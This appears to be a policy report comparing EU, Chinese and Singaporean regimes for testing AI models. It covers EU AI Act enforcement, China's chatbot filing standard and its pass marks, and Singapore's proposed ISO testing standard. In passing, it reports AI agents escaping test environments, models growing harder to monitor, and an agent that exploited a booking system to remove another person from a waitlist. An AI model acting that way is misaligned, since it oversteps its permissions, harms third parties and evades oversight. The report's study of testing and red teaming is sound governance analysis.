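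The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission can restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

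The European Commission's AI Office first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in August, when it sent formal requests for information to AI companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One group of requests covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A second group went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself under Article 92.

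In September the Commission said it was building secure environments for such tests and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). By late November it had sent both companies further questions about incidents that year in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

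By early December, the Commission had apparently not completed an evaluation of its own, restricted a model or fined anyone under these rules. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and it would suffer lasting damage if it rushed a test and a court later threw it out. But in a November open letter, three civil-society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, complained that the most demanding duties still depended on what developers declared about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

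UK AISI took three years and about a hundred staff to reach its present position, and the EU may take as long. In April 2026 UK AISI received early access to Claude Mythos Preview, but the EU did not, although its binding rules had applied for eight months. The Commission could not yet enforce those rules, and the Code requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market. A developer that shares a dangerous model only with a few American partners may not have to file a report with the EU.

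### Does the Brussels effect reach AI testing?

The "Brussels effect", a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, is the tendency of companies to follow EU rules worldwide because a separate version for Europe would cost more. It doesn't require foreign governments to adopt those rules. The effect is strongest when a company wants the European market and can't easily divide its product or its production by region.

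Model testing seems a good candidate for an EU duty that affects what companies do elsewhere. A developer sells the same model in many countries, so once it has tested for the AI Office whether the model helps people make a virus, it knows the answer for all of them. Other duties are much easier to confine to Europe. The developer can send its report only to Brussels, add a safeguard only for European users, or release the model a few months later in Europe. If EU rules have this effect on AI, the Code should change what developers test more than what they disclose or sell in other countries.

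There is little evidence so far that the Code has changed companies' safety practices worldwide. In September 2025, two months after the Code listed manipulation as one of four dangers, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own worldwide safety framework. The Code may have prompted this, but the company had studied the subject for years and might have done it anyway. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, suggested that the Code might indicate the norms that would shape global expectations, but this was a prediction.

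Outsiders have begun to assess developers against the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared eight developers' external testing with the Code's rules, and a companion document did the same for elicitation. The eight included Meta, which had refused to sign the Code, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. METR (2025) wrote a model safety framework for developers and marked the parts that came from the Code. These documents make it easier for a company in any country to adopt European rules and more awkward to ignore them, but they do not show that any company changed its tests.

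There is also good reason to doubt that the influence runs mainly from Europe to America. Leading developers were already testing for cyber and biological risks before the Code existed. The Code defines "best practice" as what the developers of these models accept as best, and most of those developers are American. The EU therefore partly turned what companies in California were already doing into a duty. This change may still matter a good deal, because a company can drop a voluntary practice when money or time runs short.

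It is hard to separate the EU's influence on outside evaluation from other causes. Meta rejected the Code in 2025, but when it signed the White House Accord in September 2026, it promised to use an independent auditor or evaluator. The attack on Hugging Face that summer and pressure from the president are the more obvious explanations, though the EU may have helped make the idea seem normal. A proper test would take a duty that was new in the Code and compare signatories with other developers before and after July 2025, but the full reports needed for this are confidential.

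The Code may also spread methods written by others. Its recitals allow developers to rely on international standards where these address the same matters. If ISO approved a test method that began as an American or Singaporean draft, a developer could use it to meet a European duty. Some early technical advice also came from outside the EU's institutions. Two months before the Code appeared, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collected practices that promote the three qualities now in Appendix 3. The EU could therefore have great influence over whether companies test but rather little over how they test.

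### Who writes the rules

Most of the criticism concerns the standards bodies. Much of what JTC 21 has to decide is political. Suppose CV-screening software wrongly rejects 8 per cent of qualified men and 11 per cent of qualified women. Engineers have no special authority to decide whether that gap counts as discrimination. But if a harmonised standard permits the gap, companies that stay within it will be presumed to comply with the law.

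Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, describe this as a dilemma of delegation, because the EU needs the expertise of private bodies but also wants to control rules with heavy political consequences. The two University of Amsterdam political scientists drew on documents, conferences and ten interviews, and many of the people they talked to would speak only off the record. They found that the Commission has more control than its critics assume. It writes the request for standards, reviews the result, can offer or withhold support, and has taken an active part in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. The Commission accepts that its involvement in AI standards has been exceptional.

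The paper also warns that if the Commission intervenes too often, people may stop believing that European standards are independent technical work. Foreign governments might then treat a JTC 21 standard as EU policy, much as they might treat a NIST guideline edited by the White House as US policy.

Companies have a further advantage because they can pay experts to attend meetings for years, which few charities or small firms can do. The office of the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigated how open and inclusive the work was and how the Commission reviewed it. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but she can't compel it to act.

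Defenders of the system can answer that company engineers know how the products work, and that a standard written without them might be impossible to follow. The Commission can also refuse to list a standard that favours industry too much. That power is weaker while the standards are late, because a refusal would prolong the wait for companies that already have a deadline and no standard to follow.

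In October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform of its standards system that would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, partly through clearer deadlines and more use of "common specifications", a fallback for when full standards are not ready. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that standards bodies would also have stronger duties to include small firms, academics and civil society, and that standards developed under EU law would be free for anyone to read. Some of these aims conflict, since consulting more people usually takes longer. Even four years would be far too slow for tests of frontier models; the Code, by comparison, was ready less than a year after the Act's publication. The proposal still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

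The Commission also wants influence abroad. Presenting the reform, its vice-president for industry, Stéphane Séjourné, argued that whoever sets standards shapes the technologies and markets of the future. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene* quotes him as saying that Europe must go on setting norms instead of following standards designed elsewhere. Europe has so far set one standard for high-risk AI.

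### Washington's objection

The American government regards rules like these as foreign interference with its companies, and its testing centre at NIST is tasked in part with resisting those it considers burdensome and unnecessary. Europeans can reply that the Act applies equally to European developers such as Mistral, and that every large market sets conditions for the products sold in it. Most of the affected American developers also signed the Code voluntarily. This doesn't prove that they support it, since a developer that refused would still have to satisfy Article 55 and might face closer questioning.

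Washington could also resist by asking developers to keep new models out of the Commission's test environments, as it did with UK AISI in September. Unlike the British institute, the Commission could respond by keeping the model off the EU market. European businesses would then lose access to a leading product while their competitors elsewhere kept it, so the Commission's threat is more credible against a company with a close rival than against one whose model is clearly the best.

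Brussels would prefer a global pact on AI. According to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk relays, it failed to persuade Trump to support one but renewed the effort after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, thought working with Congress would give Europe a chance to discuss the subject, though it would take time. But Trump is still in charge of the agencies that decide which foreign governments see unreleased American models.

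## China: national test standards for generative AI

China has published a test with pass marks for public chatbots, which the EU is still waiting for. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must assess it and file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A national standard sets how many questions the assessment includes, what share of the answers may be bad, and how often the chatbot may refuse to answer.

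### How the standard fits into the filing system

The legal duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. The measures require a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). Those phrases are vague enough to cover almost any popular chatbot.

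In February 2024, TC260 published the details of the assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). TC260 is the cybersecurity committee of the Standardization Administration of China, the government body in charge of national standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes the document as a clear standard for the assessment that Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires.

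Under TC260-003, a provider could assess its own service or hire an outside agency. It had to write a report stating whether the service met each provision, attach evidence, and submit the report when it filed. If the provider did the assessment itself, its legal representative had to sign the report, along with the people responsible for the assessment and for its legal side. A shortfall didn't automatically end the process, because the provider could show that a different measure worked equally well or explain how it planned to meet the requirement later.

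The rules became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in April 2025 and took effect that November. The "T" means that the standard is recommended, so companies may in principle ignore it. But the standard supports filing, testing and evaluation, according to the introduction to the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), so a company that ignored it would probably have to satisfy the regulator another way. European harmonised standards put similar pressure on companies.

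The 2024 document also required companies that built services on another company's model to use one already filed with the regulator, which excluded unfiled foreign models. The 2025 standard has no such clause, though the regulator may still require a filed model.

Companies whose models have to pass the test had a say in the pass mark, because they helped officials draft these texts. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei worked on both, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, worked on the first and DeepSeek on the second.

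### What the test asks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, headed "socialist core values", has eight risks. It includes both Chinese political offences, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image, and terrorism and pornography. Nine more risks are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, age or health. Five are commercial, such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are grossly inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive uses such as medical advice.

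Much of this list was not new. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* finds that the prohibitions in an early draft generally match China's existing rules for online content, with more detail in places. The Chinese word *anquan* in the standard's title means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it broadly. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a companion draft on training data, safety in that draft includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule.

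Each company writes its own questions. Its main question bank must contain at least 2,000, covering every language the service supports and every type of output, such as text and images. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so a company with a bank of 2,000 can choose the subjects of the other 870. It must update the bank at least once a month.

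Assessors then draw questions at random and check the answers for any of the 31 risks. They do this once by hand and once with software, and the service has to pass both times.

Two further question banks test refusals, one with questions the model should refuse and the other with questions it should answer. The second bank has to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects like gender and health. Without it, a cautious developer could pass by training the model to refuse any question that mentioned politics. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on the first three rows of the table below but fail the fourth.

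| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Most failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% safe | 100 unsafe answers |
| Safe content, checked by software | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% safe | 100 unsafe answers |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

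The pass marks are the same in the 2024 and 2025 texts. In the 2025 standard, the 90 per cent rule is one of the main requirements, while the two refusal percentages appear only in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text tells providers only to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer the rest.

### How many failures a passing service may have

A chatbot that gives 900 safe answers to 1,000 sampled questions just passes. By the usual calculation, its true rate of safe answers could plausibly be from about 88 to 92 per cent. A service with a true rate of 89 per cent has about a one in six chance of passing by luck on any one sample, and the standard sets no limit on how many samples a provider may draw. A service with a true rate of 91 per cent has about a one in eight chance of failing.

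The bigger weakness is that the pass mark applies to all the risks together. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on promoting terrorism, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model could give unsafe answers to all 25 and still pass if it gave no more than 75 unsafe answers to the other questions. The refusal test might not catch it either. If a bank of 500 questions has the minimum of 20 on terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and the model may answer up to 15 questions it should refuse and still pass.

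An assessor who read the results would presumably notice the problem, but the pass mark alone would not reveal it. A separate pass mark for each risk would reveal it, but the question bank would have to be much larger, because 25 questions are too few to measure a rate of 90 per cent to within 10 points.

In practice, the tests are stricter on politics because the authorities object to several political risks at once. If each risk had only the minimum number of questions, a model that spoke freely about overthrowing the socialist system, the national image and separatism would fail about 75 of the 1,000 sampled questions, and could still pass if it were otherwise very safe. But it would also fail about 36 of the 300 questions in the refusal test, more than twice the limit, so a developer can't ignore the political questions and pass by doing well on everything else.

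### A licence test rather than a measuring instrument

Each Chinese company writes its own test questions and its own rules for deciding whether an answer is unsafe. The standard also doesn't fix the model's settings or the number of attempts it gets at each question. A service that scores 97 per cent is therefore not necessarily safer than one that scores 93 per cent, because its questions, for example, may have been easier.

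The Standardization Administration of China also suggests that companies build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and test again. That is a sensible way to train a model, but the standard doesn't require companies to keep those questions out of the final test. It therefore encourages testing a model on questions it was trained on, which evaluators elsewhere warn against. The monthly updates help a little if the new questions really differ from the old ones.

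The standard's 90 per cent rule applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a company can't pass by adding a filter to a model that would otherwise fail. The company must still screen what users type.

These weaknesses matter less for a licence than for a ranking, because the regulator is checking whether a service meets a minimum. A small company can afford to run the test. About 1,600 answers have to be read by hand, which would take one person less than two weeks at two minutes each. The EU's Code of Practice sets a much higher scientific standard for testing but no pass mark.

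Much of the standard concerns records rather than the model's behaviour. For example, assessors check that a company rejected data sources in which more than 5 per cent of the content was "illegal and unhealthy". They also inspect at least 4,000 items of training data by hand for each type of content. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce the more demanding rules while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models often.

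### Dangerous capabilities

None of the 31 risks is specifically about hacking or about biological or chemical weapons. Questions on these subjects could fit under national security or prohibited content, but the test would show only whether the model gave unsafe answers to ordinary requests. A model that refused every such question would pass, even if it could help with an attack once somebody got past its refusals. American and British testers try to find out whether a model has that ability.

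In the first version of the rules, issued in 2024, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test to this advice, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. Officials may have left it out because a standard for public chatbots was the wrong place for it, rather than because they had stopped worrying about these dangers.

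China's AI Safety Governance Framework is broader. TC260 published it in September 2024 and released version 2.0 a year later. The second version covers people losing control of AI systems and the misuse of knowledge about weapons. It classifies risks and recommends countermeasures, but it does not contain a test that a laboratory could run.

Chinese research institutes have gone further on testing. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published version 2.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2026, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance maintains a benchmark called ForesightSafety Bench. Both appear in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before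 release wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down.

Many British or American evaluators would agree with that, so Chinese experts seem closer to foreign practice on extreme risks than the national standard suggests. But only the filing test has official pass marks, and a company can meet them without measuring any dangerous capability.

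### Why China wants its standards used abroad

Chinese policy has for years treated standards as a source of power. *Strategic technology competition revisited*, by Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, analyses China's policy documents on AI standards and traces this ambition to a strategy called China Standards 2035. The strategy aimed for China, known for making products, to start setting the rules for them. The paper also cites a saying from a 2023 document by China's main planning agency, which ranks firms that set standards above those that develop technology, and both above those that only sell products.

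The three researchers mainly argue that a great power now needs other countries to use its technology more than it needs to invent everything first. Standards help because a country that builds its systems around one approach finds it expensive to change. There may also be an economic reason. The researchers cite work suggesting that purely national standards slow innovation, while taking part in international standards is associated with more research spending and more patents. This is only a correlation, and countries that already do a lot of research may also send more people to standards meetings.

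China has had trouble carrying out the plan. Its proposals have met more suspicion in international bodies since the trade war with the United States began in 2018, and American export controls have made it harder for Chinese firms to get advanced chips. As Western markets close to many of these firms, the government has relied more on companies and open-source models, and has directed its diplomacy towards the Global South. It works through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building and investment abroad. Its 2025 Action Plan for Global AI Governance is part of this effort.

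According to Zhu and colleagues, the state still guides work on Chinese standards, but firms have gained influence over it, and the usual picture of a state that controls every standard is exaggerated. After the Biden administration published its own standards strategy in 2023, researchers at a Chinese government think tank criticized state involvement in the United States too, describing American policy on standards as a model of "high-intensity" government intervention.

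Encode, an American advocacy group that wants more money for NIST, reports that Chinese proposals to ISO have grown by 20 per cent a year since 2020. It also reports that local governments pay firms for getting standards accepted, which has led to many poor proposals. Encode cites documents leaked to the *Financial Times* in 2019 on facial-recognition standards that Chinese companies shaped at the ITU, China's preferred forum. These standards matter most in countries that can't afford to write their own.

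AI tests could plausibly follow the same route as these examples from cameras and telephone networks. But a ministry may accept a Chinese technical format because its Chinese equipment already uses it, and a chatbot test doesn't come with equipment in that way.

### A readiness index that counts foreign use

The World Internet Conference report takes a quieter approach to influence by helping to define good AI governance. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the report. Contributors include the British Standards Institution, the French group SaferAI, Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, but everyone in the writing group is from a Chinese university or institute or from the conference itself. The report explicitly states that it doesn't represent the position of any country.

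The assessment covers how ready 24 countries are to deal with risks from frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. It starts with 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. The answers are used to grade each country on 22 indicators, from S at the top through A and B to D. The assessment doesn't add the grades into a total or rank the countries.

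One of the 22 indicators covers safety benchmarks and datasets, including "their international influence". To get an S, a country must have its own benchmark and dataset and keep them up to date. It must also take part in joint international evaluations or run an official testing platform. Finally, foreign institutions must have used one of its benchmarks or datasets to evaluate a model. The evidence for this comes from the documents that foreign developers publish with their models.

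A country whose tests nobody else uses can therefore get no more than an A, however good the tests are. Foreign use is reasonable evidence of quality, since a careful laboratory is unlikely to adopt a bad benchmark. But a benchmark may also spread because it is free or comes from a famous university. The indicator also doesn't measure whether the foreign user based any decision on the result.

The grading penalizes countries that sensibly borrow benchmarks. A small state could run an excellent official testing platform on British and American benchmarks and get only a C on this indicator because it had produced no benchmark or dataset of its own. Such a state might be well prepared for the risks but have no influence abroad.

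Another indicator gives credit for requiring approval, a licence or a filing before a company deploys a high-risk or frontier system. China's filing system fits that description. A country without such a requirement can earn an A if it has compulsory safety measures and has suspended or restricted a system. Even so, the choice of questions favours governments that intervene before release, and an index written in Washington would probably have included different ones.

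About half of the countries' grades for institutions were an S or an A, compared with about a third of those for technical safety and evaluation. Only 5 of the 24 countries got an S or an A for controlling deployment. A "no" means only that the search found no evidence in the sources it covered, so countries that publish little may look worse than they are.

### The proposal for coordinated evaluations

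The same report proposes five areas of cooperation and puts model evaluations first. It notes that one model can get different verdicts under different benchmarks or risk categories, which makes the results hard for a foreign regulator to use. It proposes that governments and laboratories begin by comparing methods and running joint evaluations. This work could lead to shared benchmarks and agreement on how to classify risks, set test conditions and present results. Countries would explore recognising each other's results only after that.

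That order makes sense, since the Common Criteria countries accepted each other's certificates too generously at first and later had to narrow what they recognised. Under the proposal, evaluators would also distinguish the harm a model could do without safeguards from the risk that remains with them. China's filing test doesn't make that distinction, so Chinese laboratories would need additional tests to adopt the proposal.

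The proposal doesn't start from any existing national test, which probably makes it easier for other countries to accept. It is less clear who would run the joint evaluations or supply the models. The leading American developers need their government's goodwill, and in September 2026 the US government held back new models even from Britain. Open-weight models would avoid this problem, and most of the popular ones are Chinese, so joint evaluations could begin with them.

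The paper also calls for countries with more experience to share low-cost tools, materials in local languages and long-term training, and to help others develop their own methods. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which gives China a new channel for offering such help. If the organization trains officials from those countries in evaluation, Chinese methods could spread much as British ones have spread through Inspect. But officials who learn to develop their own tests may stop using Chinese ones.

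### Can the procedure travel without the speech rules?

Similar rules in another country are weak evidence that Chinese methods have spread. In his column, Carvao attributes the American agreements of May 2026 mostly to worries about hacking, and describes the Chinese system as tied to information control. He does see a common pattern, since both governments want to look at powerful models early, and the column's title suggests that testing before release moved from China to Washington. But the United States would very likely have started testing models without a Chinese example.

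The standard already has some effect abroad through Chinese models. Chinese developers have to make the raw model pass, so they have good reason to train it to avoid forbidden subjects. When they publish the weights, a company in Brazil or Germany that downloads the model also gets the effects of that training, even though nobody there has adopted a Chinese test. The Swedish agency's tests suggested that these effects may be hard to remove. They can, however, be weaker in English than in Chinese.

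The standard's political content makes formal adoption abroad difficult. A democratic government could not easily require that chatbots avoid harming the image of the Chinese state, or treat a call to end one-party rule as a safety failure. Even a government friendly to Beijing has its own national image to consider. The political questions also make it easy for rivals to dismiss the whole standard as censorship.

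Much of the procedure can be separated from those questions, though. Three of the 31 risks plainly concern protecting China's political order. At 50 questions each, they make up 150 of the 2,000 questions in the bank, or 7.5 per cent. Two more, covering "false and harmful information" and whatever else the law prohibits, depend heavily on who decides what is false or illegal. Most of the remaining risks would be familiar to a European regulator. A ministry in another country could replace the Chinese political risks with its own concerns and keep the random sampling, the monthly updates and the checks by both people and software. The paired refusal tests are especially worth copying, because if a test only penalises bad answers, a model can do well by refusing every question.

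The 2025 text may be slightly easier for other countries to reuse. TC260-003 defined its subject as services to the public within the People's Republic of China, while the new definition mentions only "the public". The change may just be tidier drafting.

But little about the procedure is distinctively Chinese once a country removes the Chinese content. Drawing a random sample and setting a pass rate is ordinary quality control. A ministry that adopted the procedure would not depend on Beijing for new questions, unlike users of "The Last Ones", who may depend on London. It would also inherit the procedure's weaknesses, including self-written questions and a single pass mark for all risks.

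The speech rules could also help the standard spread among governments that want to control what chatbots say. These governments could replace China's list of forbidden subjects with their own and have a cheap, tested way to enforce it. Tim Rühlig, an analyst at the EU's Institute for Security Studies whom Encode quotes, thinks only a tiny share of Chinese technical standards reflects authoritarian values, but those few could have a large effect if they became international. A version of the filing test with a blank list of risks would look neutral to an ISO committee, but its effect would depend on which risks each country listed.

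## Singapore: a proposed ISO standard for testing generative AI

Singapore wants ISO to publish a test method that draws on Singapore's own tools. The country has about six million people and no frontier developer, so it lacks the market power of the EU and China and the early access to models that Britain usually gets. But it writes free testing software and has a vote on SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee for AI. In 2025 the committee took on Singapore's proposal for testing chatbots and similar systems, ISO/IEC 42119-8. Experts had written a working draft by mid-2026, and publication is probably about two years away.

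### Singapore's domestic tools

In 2022 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched AI Verify, a toolkit for testing conventional machine-learning models, such as those that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. It tests fairness by comparing the model's errors for different groups, such as men and women, and robustness by changing the inputs slightly and checking whether the predictions change. It also estimates which inputs influenced a decision most. The company using the toolkit answers questions about how it manages the model, and the software puts the answers and test results into a report that has no pass mark.

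The following year Singapore set up the AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary that develops the tools with companies. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) announced that the foundation would "shape the future of international AI standards", so Singapore wanted to export these methods before the ISO proposal.

Moonshot, released in 2024, is software for testing language models. For a benchmark, the tester chooses a set of prompts and a scoring rule, and the software sends the prompts to one or more models and scores the responses. For red teaming, the tester writes hostile prompts, compares how several models respond, and can have the software rewrite the prompts to find one that works. A clinic could use a benchmark to measure how often its chatbot gives wrong advice, and red teaming to check whether a determined user can make it reveal patients' records.

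The January 2026 Starter Kit is guidance for testing a finished application rather than the model inside it. Some risks arise only in the application. For example, a model can't leak a bank's customer records until the bank connects it to them. According to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the kit lists five main risks and explains which tests to run for each and how to interpret the results.

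IMDA added a second kit in October, for AI agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) explains that the kit covers how an agent reached a result as well as the result itself. Testers check the agent's logs to see which tools it used, what information it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions. In a recent Australian case, an agent that was supposed to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have counted that as a success.

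The AI Verify Foundation also accredits testing companies. It assesses their technical competence against guidelines such as the Starter Kit, looks at their finances and track record, and charges no fee. It announced the first five on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Alex Leung, a co-founder of Vulcan, had complained in May that many testers just run public datasets or generic jailbreak prompts against a client's system. He argued that a proper test has to fit the application, its data and the threats it faces. Vulcan benefits if clients believe this, but the argument is reasonable. Tailored tests are hard to reconcile with an international standard, though, because a standard is meant to make results comparable.

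### What the proposal covers

The text that Singapore submitted to the committee is public. The British Standards Institution's page *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* gives the scope as "prompt-based text-to-text" systems that use generative AI. This covers chatbots, summarisers and programs that write code, but not image generators. The method is for "quality assessment", which includes safety. The risks mentioned include invented facts, toxic content, bias and the disclosure of sensitive data.

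The proposal combines benchmarking with red teaming and would explain the strengths and limits of each. Benchmark testers set a target in advance, while red teamers improvise. A thousand fixed health questions can show whether a chatbot has improved since last year, but they won't reveal an attack that nobody thought to include. A red teamer may find that attack without learning how often ordinary users would run into the problem. The document would also cover how to analyse, interpret and record the results.

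The proposal limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, on the grounds that governments and companies mostly red-team this way at present. It excludes data poisoning, where an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and model inversion, where an attacker reconstructs training data from the model's answers. This limit keeps the document manageable, but a hospital whose chatbot did well would not learn from the tests whether someone had poisoned its training data.

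The standard would leave testers a great deal of freedom. The proposal describes a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" that states what an assessment should cover but omits technical quantities, and gives the minimum number of prompts as its example of an omitted quantity. Two laboratories could therefore both say they had followed the standard after running very different tests. Suppose they test a bank's chatbot for leaks of customer data, one with 50 prompts and the other with 2,000, and neither gets a leak. If the prompts were a random sample of the attacks the bank will face, the first result would be compatible with a leak rate of up to about 6 per cent, and the second with a rate of up to about 0.15 per cent. These figures use the usual shortcut for a 95 per cent upper limit when n attempts produce no failures, which is 3/n.

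*Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, 2026) says the standard will make results more reproducible and comparable. It could make reports easier to compare, especially if the final text requires laboratories to state how many prompts they used. But it can't make the scores comparable unless it specifies more of the test. China's filing standard, despite its faults, does require a sample of 1,000 questions.

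### How a proposal becomes an ISO document

To propose a new project, a national standards body submits a form and an outline, and the committee's members vote on the proposal. Under the rules in force in 2025, a proposal needed the support of two-thirds of the participating members that voted, not counting abstentions, and at least five members had to commit experts to the work. SC 42 had 40 participating members in 2024. If all of them voted, 27 would have to agree, so neither the United States nor China could block a proposal alone.

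National bodies then nominate experts to a working group, which writes the draft. The experts speak for themselves rather than for their countries and try to agree on the wording through discussion. The proposer can nominate the project leader, who manages the text. National bodies comment formally once the draft goes to the full committee, and anyone else normally has to contribute through one of them. BSI's page, for example, has a form for public comments on the proposal.

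| Stage | What happens | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on the form and outline | 8 or 12 weeks |
| Preparation | Nominated experts write a working draft | No fixed time |
| Committee | National bodies comment and the experts revise | Usually 8 weeks or more per round of comments |
| Approval | Members vote on the final draft | 8 weeks for Part 2 of this series |
| Publication | ISO and IEC edit and issue the document | 3 months for Part 2 |

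Singapore's document would be a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or members aren't ready to agree on a full International Standard. It would again need approval from two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote. An International Standard also has to go out to all the national bodies in ISO and IEC, which takes longer but gives the text more authority. A technical specification is less certain to count as an international standard under the WTO rule on technical regulations.

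The vote on Singapore's final draft will follow new procedures. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the parent committee of SC 42, announced that a single set would replace the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 versions from 5 October 2026.

### Where the draft stands

The vote on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's project record, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, lists 12 September 2025 as the start of work and names a working group that SC 42 shares with the committee on software engineering. In June 2026, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* listed the project at stage 20.00, the beginning of the preparation stage, with a first working-group draft. The project may have advanced since then.

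On 20 April 2026, as SC 42 opened a five-day plenary in Singapore, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore announced that the country "has put forward a new international standard". This made the project sound newer and more official than it was. Voting on the proposal had closed ten months earlier and the project was already under way, so the plenary did not have to decide whether to start it.

The agencies also called it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI, and Ler (2026) repeated the claim in *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing*. The claim is true only in a narrow sense, because South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) had already proposed Part 7 of the same series, on red teaming. SC 42 registered that project on 15 April 2025, and it applies to all types of AI system (ISS, *Artificial intelligence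 — Testing of AI — Part 7*). The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness* gives misbehaving generative AI as its example of what the Korean method would catch. Singapore's part covers fewer types of system but adds benchmarking.

### Why a small state would choose ISO

At ISO, Singapore's vote counts as much as America's or China's. Proposing a standard gives a country additional influence, because other delegations have to respond to its outline and argue for each change they want. A state with a few good specialists can do this for much less than the cost of building a frontier AI laboratory.

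Hosting the April plenary helped Singapore informally. Its officials could open the meeting, explain their project and show visitors the domestic tools, though Singapore gained no extra vote. More than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies were expected, including delegates from the United States and China. *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026) reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said in his speech that testing was a major gap in existing standards.

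Singapore also has a commercial motive. Fu (2026), in *Speech by Minister-in-charge of Trade Relations Grace Fu*, told a standards conference in June that a company meeting a recognised standard enters a new market with its credibility already established. She also wants international testing and certification firms to base more of their work in Singapore. If foreign buyers start asking for tests under 42119-8, the companies that IMDA's foundation has accredited will already have several years of practice with similar methods.

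A small exporter that trades with both the United States and China would rather not choose between their tests. An ISO standard lets it tell both that it follows an international method. Fu described Singapore as a "trusted, neutral regional quality hub", and that neutrality is probably an advantage over NIST, which has instructions to secure American dominance of international standards.

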